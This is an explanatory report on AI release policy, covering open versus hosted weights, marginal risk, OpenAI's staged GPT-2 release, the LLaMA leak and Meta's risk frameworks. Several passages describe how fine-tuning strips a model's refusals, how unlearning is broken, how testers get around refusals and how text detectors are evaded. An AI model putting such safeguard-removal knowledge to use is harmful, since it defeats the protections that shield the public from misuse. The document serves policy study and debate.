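# How AI labs decide what to publish, release as open weights, restrict or share only with peers

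## What a lab decides when it publishes or releases something

AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop advanced AI, have to decide who may read their research and who may use their models. A lab can publish a result in full, put a model online for anyone to download, or sell access to a model while monitoring how it is used. It can also share a result or model in confidence with a few outside experts or a government, or keep it internal. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, looked at the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for when a lab should let outsiders download an advanced model, so each lab largely sets its own.

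Other fields have settled this choice in different ways. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, contrast computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after warning the maker, with nuclear security and biosecurity, where researchers withhold more. In February 2019, AI researchers began to argue about which practice suited their field, after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back its larger versions for fear of misuse.

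### What there is to release, and to whom

"Release" covers several different things: the finding that something works, a description of the lab's method, the code that carries out the method, and the data used to train the model.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. When a lab publishes the weights for anyone to download, the release is called open-weight, whether or not it includes the data and code. The alternative is hosted access, in which the lab keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests through a web page or, from their own software, through an API.

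The audience may be the public, or only vetted users who pass a check, sign a licence or accept monitoring (gated access). In peer-only disclosure, the lab shares the work in confidence with chosen experts, other labs or a government, either before publication or instead of it. The lab may also keep the work internal. In a staged release, the lab widens the audience step by step and makes a new decision at each step.

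Suppose a lab trains a model, Larch, that finds security flaws in software far better than earlier models did, thanks to a new training method. The lab might decide like this:

| Item | What the holder gains | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Knowledge that such a model is possible | Everyone, in a blog post |
| Method | A recipe for building something similar | Three researchers at other labs, in confidence |
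| Code | A working version of the recipe | Nobody outside |
| Data | The training material, and a way to check what Larch learned from | A government testing institute |
| Weights | Larch itself, to run and alter | Nobody outside |
| Hosted use | Larch's answers, under the lab's rules | Vetted security firms |

A second lab with the same model could publish the weights and keep the method, code and data to itself, which is the common pattern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most models called "open source" come without the training pipeline or the datasets. DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, requires separate approvals for publishing weights and opening hosted access.

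A lab also sets the permissions for what it releases. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) distinguishes between the materials a lab publishes, what others may do with them, and how the lab organises development and maintenance. Two labs can publish the same kind of file, one for any use and the other for research only. But licences restrain only people who respect them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's open-weight models for military purposes that the licence forbids.

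The choices also affect one another. Once Larch's weights are public, limits on the hosted version protect very little, because anyone with the hardware can run a copy without those limits. If the lab releases both the code and the data, an outsider with enough money could train something close to the original. And if the lab sells Larch to security firms, other people will almost certainly learn that the model exists.

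### Why weights are a special case

A lab can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release. Websites that distribute the files can stop new downloads, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing copies remain and users can share them directly. The host of a closed model can also fix a fault for every user at once, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes no way to ensure that every copy of an open model receives a safety update. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

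Some safeguards against misuse, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the lab's servers, so they don't cover copies of the model that others run from released weights. Those copies keep only the safeguards that training put into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and outsiders can train that tendency away. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest set of examples, can do this with a small number of harmful examples, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. They also report that researchers have broken "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Developers also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it to ordinary work.

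The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned. However, users can still give the model the missing information when they use it.

The lab also cannot monitor how people use copies of the model on their own machines. When the model runs on the lab's servers, the lab sees requests, can notice a pattern of abuse and can block an account. Commercial hosting services know which models they run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring through them, but this does not cover private computers.

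One skilled team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and post the altered version online, where people without that skill can download it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a hosted model. A developer can test this by attempting the alteration before release, which is called worst-case fine-tuning.

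Hosted access is not safe in itself. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and fine-tuning can override safeguards there too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer without examining how well its defences work.

A person who can download a model cannot necessarily run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which is what people need to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skill, interfaces and tools) and utility (whether the model does the task well, for example in the user's language). Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, so at least $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a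 personal computer. A hosted model with a good chat page may reach far more people, including malicious ones, than a huge file that few can load. But hardware requirements only delay wider use of a published file, because the file remains available as costs fall, and the lab does not control how long that takes.

### What openness gives in return

Outsiders can check an open-weight model in ways they cannot check a hosted one. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights. Scientists also need the same model to repeat an experiment later, and companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, for which the researchers had to use models without safety filters. Some checks require the training data as well as the weights, such as finding out whether a model's bias comes from that data.

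The second large benefit is that people can adapt the model to their own needs. A hospital can run it on its own machines and keep patient records there. Speakers of a language the developer neglected can train the model further in that language.

Open weights also lower the cost of entering the market. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues price at about $6 million at early 2024 rates. A firm that builds on the published weights avoids that cost. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, more than half of commercially available foundation models, the large general models on which others build, were open-weight in 2025. Open weights do much less to reduce concentration among chipmakers and data-centre owners.

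Open models can also help defenders, because security teams can inspect and modify them, run them on their own systems when an attack comes, and depend less on a handful of suppliers. Tse and colleagues say that whether this lowers the total risk depends on defenders adapting faster than models improve and attackers get hold of them.

### Marginal risk

Books and websites already explain almost anything a model can explain, so the useful measure is a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models, tools and publications. Kapoor and colleagues developed a procedure for assessing this. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist, looks for evidence that open models add to it, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. They checked seven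 earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

In one of their two worked examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person. Some of these models run on a phone, and nobody can recall a model once it is released.

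The low estimate of marginal risk for software flaws dates from February 2024 and explicitly assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents finding previously unknown flaws, which both attackers and defenders can use. A model released with open weights stays available even after the estimate of its marginal risk goes out of date.

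If each lab uses the last model someone else released as its baseline, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows. The OECD commentary calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises against relying on marginal assessments alone. Kapoor and colleagues say that their procedure does not determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding the model or cover unforeseen dangers.

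### Information hazards, and who gains from publication

Releasing weights is an extreme case of what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his categories fit the items in Larch's table. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and a file of weights fits this category. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a competent physicist who learns that a fission bomb is possible already knows where to work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one dangerous possibility among many that are already public. A lab may create one by announcing that it is withholding something, and Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to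 suppress information tend to draw attention to it.

He set out to catalogue harms, without estimating how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe address part of that comparison by asking whether disclosing a given result helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would prevent the misuse.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery anyway or cannot apply it. Which attackers gain most depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight mostly helps strong teams that had come close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, and model weights help those that could not pay for the training.

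The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: whether publication will lead more people to work on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and whether it can spread without too much expense or difficulty.

The case for disclosing software flaws is usually good. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy would have given little protection. These conditions led to the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who must repair a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since had to adapt this custom to findings in cryptography.

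AI researchers borrowed computer security's reasoning about disclosure along with its vocabulary, and Shevlane and Dafoe think that this was a mistake. Their comparison cases show how much the benefit of disclosure depends on whether a fix is available. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the remedy was to replace locks building by building. Some viruses have no vaccine, and a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help anyone build a bunker against a nuclear attack.

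Misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than software bugs. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no update will change. Detection offers only limited help. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter its output and found that the articles that got through were harder to detect. Detecting synthetic voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

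Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements. They set aside the scientific and economic value of publishing, so a finding that publication would worsen misuse does not by itself justify secrecy. Larch also shows how the two kinds of problem can mix, because patches may fix each flaw the model finds but can't address the general availability of a machine that finds flaws.

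Shevlane and Dafoe contradict the marginal-risk approach on one point. Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both considerations and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This rule is hard on a lab whose rival has already released an equivalent, since the lab's restraint then changes nothing. But without some such rule, each lab can cite the others to justify its own release, and the risk can keep growing in small steps.

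### Steps between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues propose that labs open a model in proportion to its demonstrated safety. Most systems could remain open to all. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank checks applicants before sharing health data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they use the model without holding its weights. A model that fits none of these arrangements would stay unreleased. The proposal leaves the thresholds to government safety institutes and outside experts, so it is more useful for describing how open a lab made a model than for judging whether that was the right choice. The steps are also uneven, because vetted researchers who download the weights can copy them, which creates most of the difficulties of an open-weight release.

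Tse and colleagues sort models into zones: full release for green, restricted or staged release for yellow, and suspension for red. Their example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI staff helped write the framework, so this account is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

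### Reasons and motives

Safety, commerce and law can all lead to the same decision. A lab may withhold its training data because they contain dangerous biological information, copyrighted books or personal information, or because they are what competitors most want. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the loss of intellectual property to a rival firm, so calling something an "information hazard" does not necessarily mean that it threatens public safety. Labs can also have mixed motives for openness. Özcan and colleagues mention a belief in open science and in the value of public scrutiny, as well as the wish to make a rival's product cheap or to raise demand for one's own.

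Outsiders can easily misread a lab's decision, as an example from Özcan and colleagues shows. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues present this as one company withholding for safety what another gives away. But they also describe Anthropic as a developer of closed models, and a company that sells hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private whatever the tests show. The warning may have been sincere, but safety may not have been why Anthropic withheld the weights.

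A lab's stated reason is therefore only evidence of its motive. Other evidence includes whether the lab withheld the dangerous parts and published the harmless ones, whether it let any outsider examine what it withheld, and whether it followed the same rule when doing so cost it money.

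## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening a user typed, sometimes for a page or more. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but, contrary to the custom of the field, withheld most of it.

GPT-2 came in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (here, the same thing as weights). OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and the weights of the smallest version. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

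OpenAI said it limited the release because it was concerned about misuse. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment and did not claim to be sure it was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their copy, but hoped that withholding the model would keep the number of groups that could do this small at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

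### How OpenAI reached the decision

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. OpenAI's staff spent much of 2018 playing with the model and showing samples to other people, some of whom urged them not to release it before the American elections that November. By the start of 2019, the model was producing fake news about Brexit that alarmed the staff further.

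Fear of misuse was only part of the reason for the staged release. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was also "a symbolic thing". He argued that progress would speed up, and that labs would not be ready in five years if they did not start changing their publication habits while this still looked like a joke. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

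In January 2019, Google researchers named "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related model. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the ordinary way and wanted to shape the discussion before Google did.

### The four stages

In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced the staged release, and said it would also let selected partners study the larger models before the public got them.

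| 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text, a document on the model's biases |

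(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

For the May release, OpenAI said it had considered how easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help this required, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses it had seen or could infer, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and what experts advised. It judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train something similar.

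OpenAI never quantified these factors. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, came closest to naming a condition for stopping the release. OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months, but a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change that. It did not say how serious the findings or how extensive the misuse would have to be.

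### What OpenAI and its partners studied between stages

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, at Cornell University, tested whether people believed articles written by GPT-2. A person chose which of the model's samples to show readers, as a propagandist would, so the results reflect human selection as well as the model's writing. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the post releasing the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

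For the last stage, the Cornell team compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the largest. But this reasoning has the "boiling frog" problem with marginal risk, in which each release makes the next one easier to justify. Credibility rose by 0.84 points from the 355-million model to the largest, and 0.65 of that came with the model OpenAI had published in August.

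A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. The centre found no extremists who were misusing the model. OpenAI had said that adverse findings from partners might change its plan, but it went ahead with the release.

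OpenAI trained a detector that caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model. It considered this too low for a detector used alone, and in August it had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. This difference in accuracy greatly changes the number of false alarms. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which machines wrote 10,000, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags are false. At 99.9% accuracy, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

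OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect and that fine-tuning made detection harder still. Publishing the detector let people practise evading it.

Two more partners, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas, worked on the model's biases and on detection after fine-tuning.

### The outside copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of the groups that could have undermined OpenAI's staged release by releasing a large model chose not to, at least for a while. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, declined to release a large version. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator and pointed to what others had already released.

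In May, the team behind the fake-news model Grover held back its largest models but published the training code, which OpenAI had not released for GPT-2. Researchers could get the largest model by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who told Shevlane that he would look up the sender's name on Google. The team published the largest model in September, reasoning that similar models were by then available.

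In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody talked him out of it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post from that summer that quotes him, he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800, and also used free computing from Google. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, and two of the model's developers spoke with him for an hour. They told him more about the dangers than OpenAI had published, but he still leaned towards release.

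Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of very capable AI, changed his mind with a different argument. Shlegeris did not think that releasing GPT-2 would do much harm. What mattered to him was the custom. Some later model would be dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be used to letting one another take their time. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private. (He later led Conjecture, a company with a policy of keeping research private.)

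Withholding his copy protected nobody directly, because it turned out to be weaker than even the smallest GPT-2. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that this meant he gave up little by withholding it, and perhaps saved face. His decision is better evidence of what persuades people than of how risky the model was. He was sympathetic to OpenAI but unconvinced by its case about GPT-2, and changed his mind because of an argument about future models.

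In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated. The students had never worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's published code and rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had. They reported that their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard tests. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success, and according to Shevlane they never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

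### How long withholding lasted

Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious users by four to seven months and calls it a partial success. The delay depended on the cost of training a copy and on the restraint of every group able to train one. He puts the cost at $25,000 to $50,000, which was too much for most individuals but not for a university department. OpenAI's paper described the method, and Google was providing the computing for free. Any capable group could end the delay by releasing its own model, and by the time OpenAI published its largest model in November, a comparable one had been online since August. The company said it finished the staged release anyway to give others a complete test case.

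A staged release can also fail because someone leaks the weights, even if nobody replicates the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 also kept falling. By 2024, training a model of its class from scratch cost around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Withholding such a model gains only months, so it makes sense only if somebody can use that time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, says OpenAI hoped for time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. The work on bias and detection was done, but it is much harder to show that society adjusted to machine-written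 text in nine months.

### The objections

Many researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Newspapers reported that AI was becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase repeated in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, one of two opposing essays in the online magazine The Gradient. According to Shevlane, the suspicion was hard to avoid because a lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming that the model is new, and academics already felt that company labs took too much credit.

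OpenAI replied that the decision was a trial run for harder cases. The interviews support this, but they also show that the critics were partly right, since the company wanted attention for its stance and wanted to speak before Google. But Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that this made copying it more attractive. This is a fair example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

The second complaint was that researchers could not check OpenAI's results on the large models or look for defences against them. Zellers thought that withholding the models was the greatest danger, because attackers would eventually build similar ones and defenders would have had no practice. OpenAI's own work partly supported him, since detectors trained on the output of larger models were more accurate. The company responded by releasing sample outputs to everyone and giving partners full access.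 In August it named four partner institutions, which it had chosen itself. The Stanford report later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that outsiders would not fear losing it if they published something unflattering.

Others said that the threat was overstated. GPT-2 used existing methods on a larger scale, and one researcher joked on Twitter that a 0.8 gain on a standard test had made it dangerous. OpenAI admitted that the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time on familiar topics, did worse on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had also picked the samples in its announcement by hand, though it thought they were fairly typical.

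The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to comparisons between GPT-2 and older tools such as Photoshop by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

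On GPT-2 itself the sceptics were probably closer to the truth. Even Shlegeris, who defended the policy, expected little direct harm.

### Did the absence of misuse show that the caution was unnecessary?

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Critics of the policy can cite this as proof that there was never anything to fear.

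OpenAI's statement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse is less reassuring than it looks, because the company made it on the day it released its largest model. Until then it had mainly been watching the smaller models, which it had judged safe enough to publish. The exception was a copy of the largest model made by researchers at Brown University, which had been out for less than three months. OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded weights, and its detector was not reliable enough to find the text they generated. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

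The lack of observed misuse is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed misuse if it had occurred. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that misuse was happening. If OpenAI had a 20% chance of noticing it, seeing none should lower that estimate to about 44%. If OpenAI had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to about 9%. For a few thousand fake reviews or comments, the chance of detection seems closer to 20%. A large political campaign would have been more likely to leave traces, so the lack of observed misuse does count against the most dramatic predictions.

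Even strong evidence that GPT-2 was not misused would not settle whether the caution was a mistake, because the delay may have prevented some misuse and OpenAI had to decide in February without knowing what would happen. The better criticism is that OpenAI never said what evidence would have made it stop or speed up the release. Looking back in 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared forecasts like OpenAI's to market bets, since one can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

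### What followed

In June 2019 OpenAI began working on norms for publishing research with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups. The Partnership's recommendations, issued in 2021, asked researchers to discuss the potential harms of their work in their papers, research managers to consider such harms earlier in a project and credit staff who point them out, and conferences to make them part of peer review. The recommendations covered papers, and OpenAI took a different approach to its next models.

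GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described the model in a detailed paper but offered it only through an API, with no later stage for releasing the weights to the public. The company explained that paying customers would fund its research, that few outsiders could run such a large model anyway, and that it could respond to abuse on a service it controlled. The ability to respond to abuse addresses the main weakness of the GPT-2 scheme, in which no stage could be reversed. The funding reason is commercial and would have applied to a harmless model too.

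With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing the method as well. Its technical report gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. A team like the one at Brown would have had no published method to follow. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have withheld these details for safety alone. The company did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

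## Meta's changes of policy from LLaMA to Muse

OpenAI published less with each new model after GPT-2, while Meta changed its release policy several times. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, then gave those of the next generations to almost anyone under its own licence. It kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and returned to open weights that August.

### The LLaMA leak

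Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the models and a paper on how it had trained them, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta said it would judge applications case by case and consider people from universities, governments, civil society and industrial research labs. Applicants also had to accept a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. Meta said it set these limits to prevent misuse.

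Meta screened applicants on who they were and what they promised to do, but nothing technical stopped an approved applicant from passing on the downloaded files. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which has no central server to shut down because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

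This kind of access control becomes less effective as more people are approved. If Meta had approved 1,000 applicants and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 63%. Stricter vetting lowers the risk from each person, but a single leak makes the files available to everyone.

After the leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a program that downloaded the weights, but this did not stop the torrent. Meta said its approach balanced responsibility and openness, but acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks before the release.

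The leak also had advantages for Meta. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and hobbyists began adapting the models. In an internal memo that became public in May, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were improving its model for free. The memo does not show that Meta wanted the leak.

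### The Llama licences

Meta dropped the research-only rule when it released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Anyone who accepted the model's licence could download the weights and build commercial products with them free of charge. Meta released Llama 3 on similar terms in April 2024.

Users had to follow a policy that banned uses such as weapons development. They could not use the models' output to improve other language models, although Meta relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission. Unlike the weapons ban, which concerns public safety, this rule affects only Meta's largest competitors. Because of such restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected to Meta calling Llama open source.

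In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained why Meta released its Llama models openly. He argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, but he also gave business reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's platform, as it had depended on Apple's. And since it did not sell access to its models, giving them away did not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

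### The two versions of Meta's framework

In addition to the licences, which set rules for users, Meta published the *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). It covered when Meta would stop developing a model or refuse to release it. Meta published the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026.

In both versions, Meta starts with catastrophes it wants to prevent and identifies "threat scenarios", or ways a model could help cause one. In one of the 2026 scenarios, a small group with low or moderate skill learns to do the complex laboratory work needed for a known chemical or biological weapon. Meta then rates each model by how much it would contribute to such a scenario.

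| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. *Stop development.* | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment. *Develop with mitigations.* |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. *Do not release.* | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. *Deploy with mitigations.* |
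| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant help. *Release.* | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. *Deploy.* |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential, controlling factor. It "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor, which is an easier test to meet. So Meta now counts more models as dangerous, but its instructions for dealing with them sound milder. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

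The change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations" matters less than it seems, because under both versions a critical model has to wait for adequate safeguards, and in 2025 Meta already planned to use safeguards to bring high-risk models down to moderate. Meta more clearly loosened its limits on who may handle a critical model inside the company. In 2025 it restricted access to a small number of experts, but in 2026 it promised only "heightened access controls".

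Meta also changed the baseline it uses to judge risk. In 2025 it considered only catastrophes that people could not already bring about with existing tools and resources, so a rival's release could make Meta's own model look harmless (the "boiling frog" problem). The 2026 version avoids this by comparing with what people could do without general-purpose AI. But the old baseline remains in Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, because the comparison group may use existing AI models.

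Meta's test for hacking ability is the most specific in the 2026 version. The model first attempts simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, with ten tries at each. If its success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. This filter is fairly cautious because a model with a 13% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. It stays high-risk if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

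Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. If a model is above moderate risk, Meta wants it to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in the BioTIER test, and at least 40% when testers use known methods of getting around refusals. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts when testers use these methods and still meet that criterion. Meta says the criteria include other evidence and that it may raise the figures for riskier models.

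### Who decides, and whether open weights are ever ruled out

Under Meta's 2025 policy, a "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 version gives that decision to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and the director of alignment and risk, who works under him. They assign the model's risk level before safeguards, then decide whether to request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Wang also leads the development of Meta's models, so the executive with perhaps the most to gain from a release has the power to approve it. Meta's board oversees compliance, and outside experts may advise, but no outsider has a veto.

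No level in either version rules out open weights while still allowing hosted access. In 2025 a high rating barred every kind of release until Meta had reduced the risk. In 2026 Meta judges the safeguards against the planned form of release. For a hosted model, it considers attackers who can only send requests. For open weights it also considers attackers who can train the model further, and it promises worst-case fine-tuning. (OpenAI and Thinking Machines have published results from tests of this kind.)

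This could rule out open weights in practice. If a model is dangerous before safeguards and Meta's main safeguard is training it to refuse, a hosted version might still pass with filters and monitoring added, while the open-weight version should fail. But the two officials decide how skilled an attacker to assume, and Meta has set no numerical threshold that would require them to reject a release.

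In 2025 Meta also wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the matching passage of the 2026 version, Meta still praises sharing weights but leaves out this intention. The day after publishing that version, Meta launched its first closed flagship model.

### Muse Spark closed, Muse Glimmer open

Muse Spark came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division behind Meta's rebuilt AI effort. Fortune (2026) reported that few people could use it outside Meta's own products. Selected users got a private preview of an API, and Wang said that Meta planned to open-source future versions.

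The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggested a commercial reason, that Meta's enormous spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself. This is the outlet's interpretation, not a documented motive, but it fits Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, in which he said Meta could afford to give models away because it did not sell access to them. That reason weakens once the company starts offering an API.

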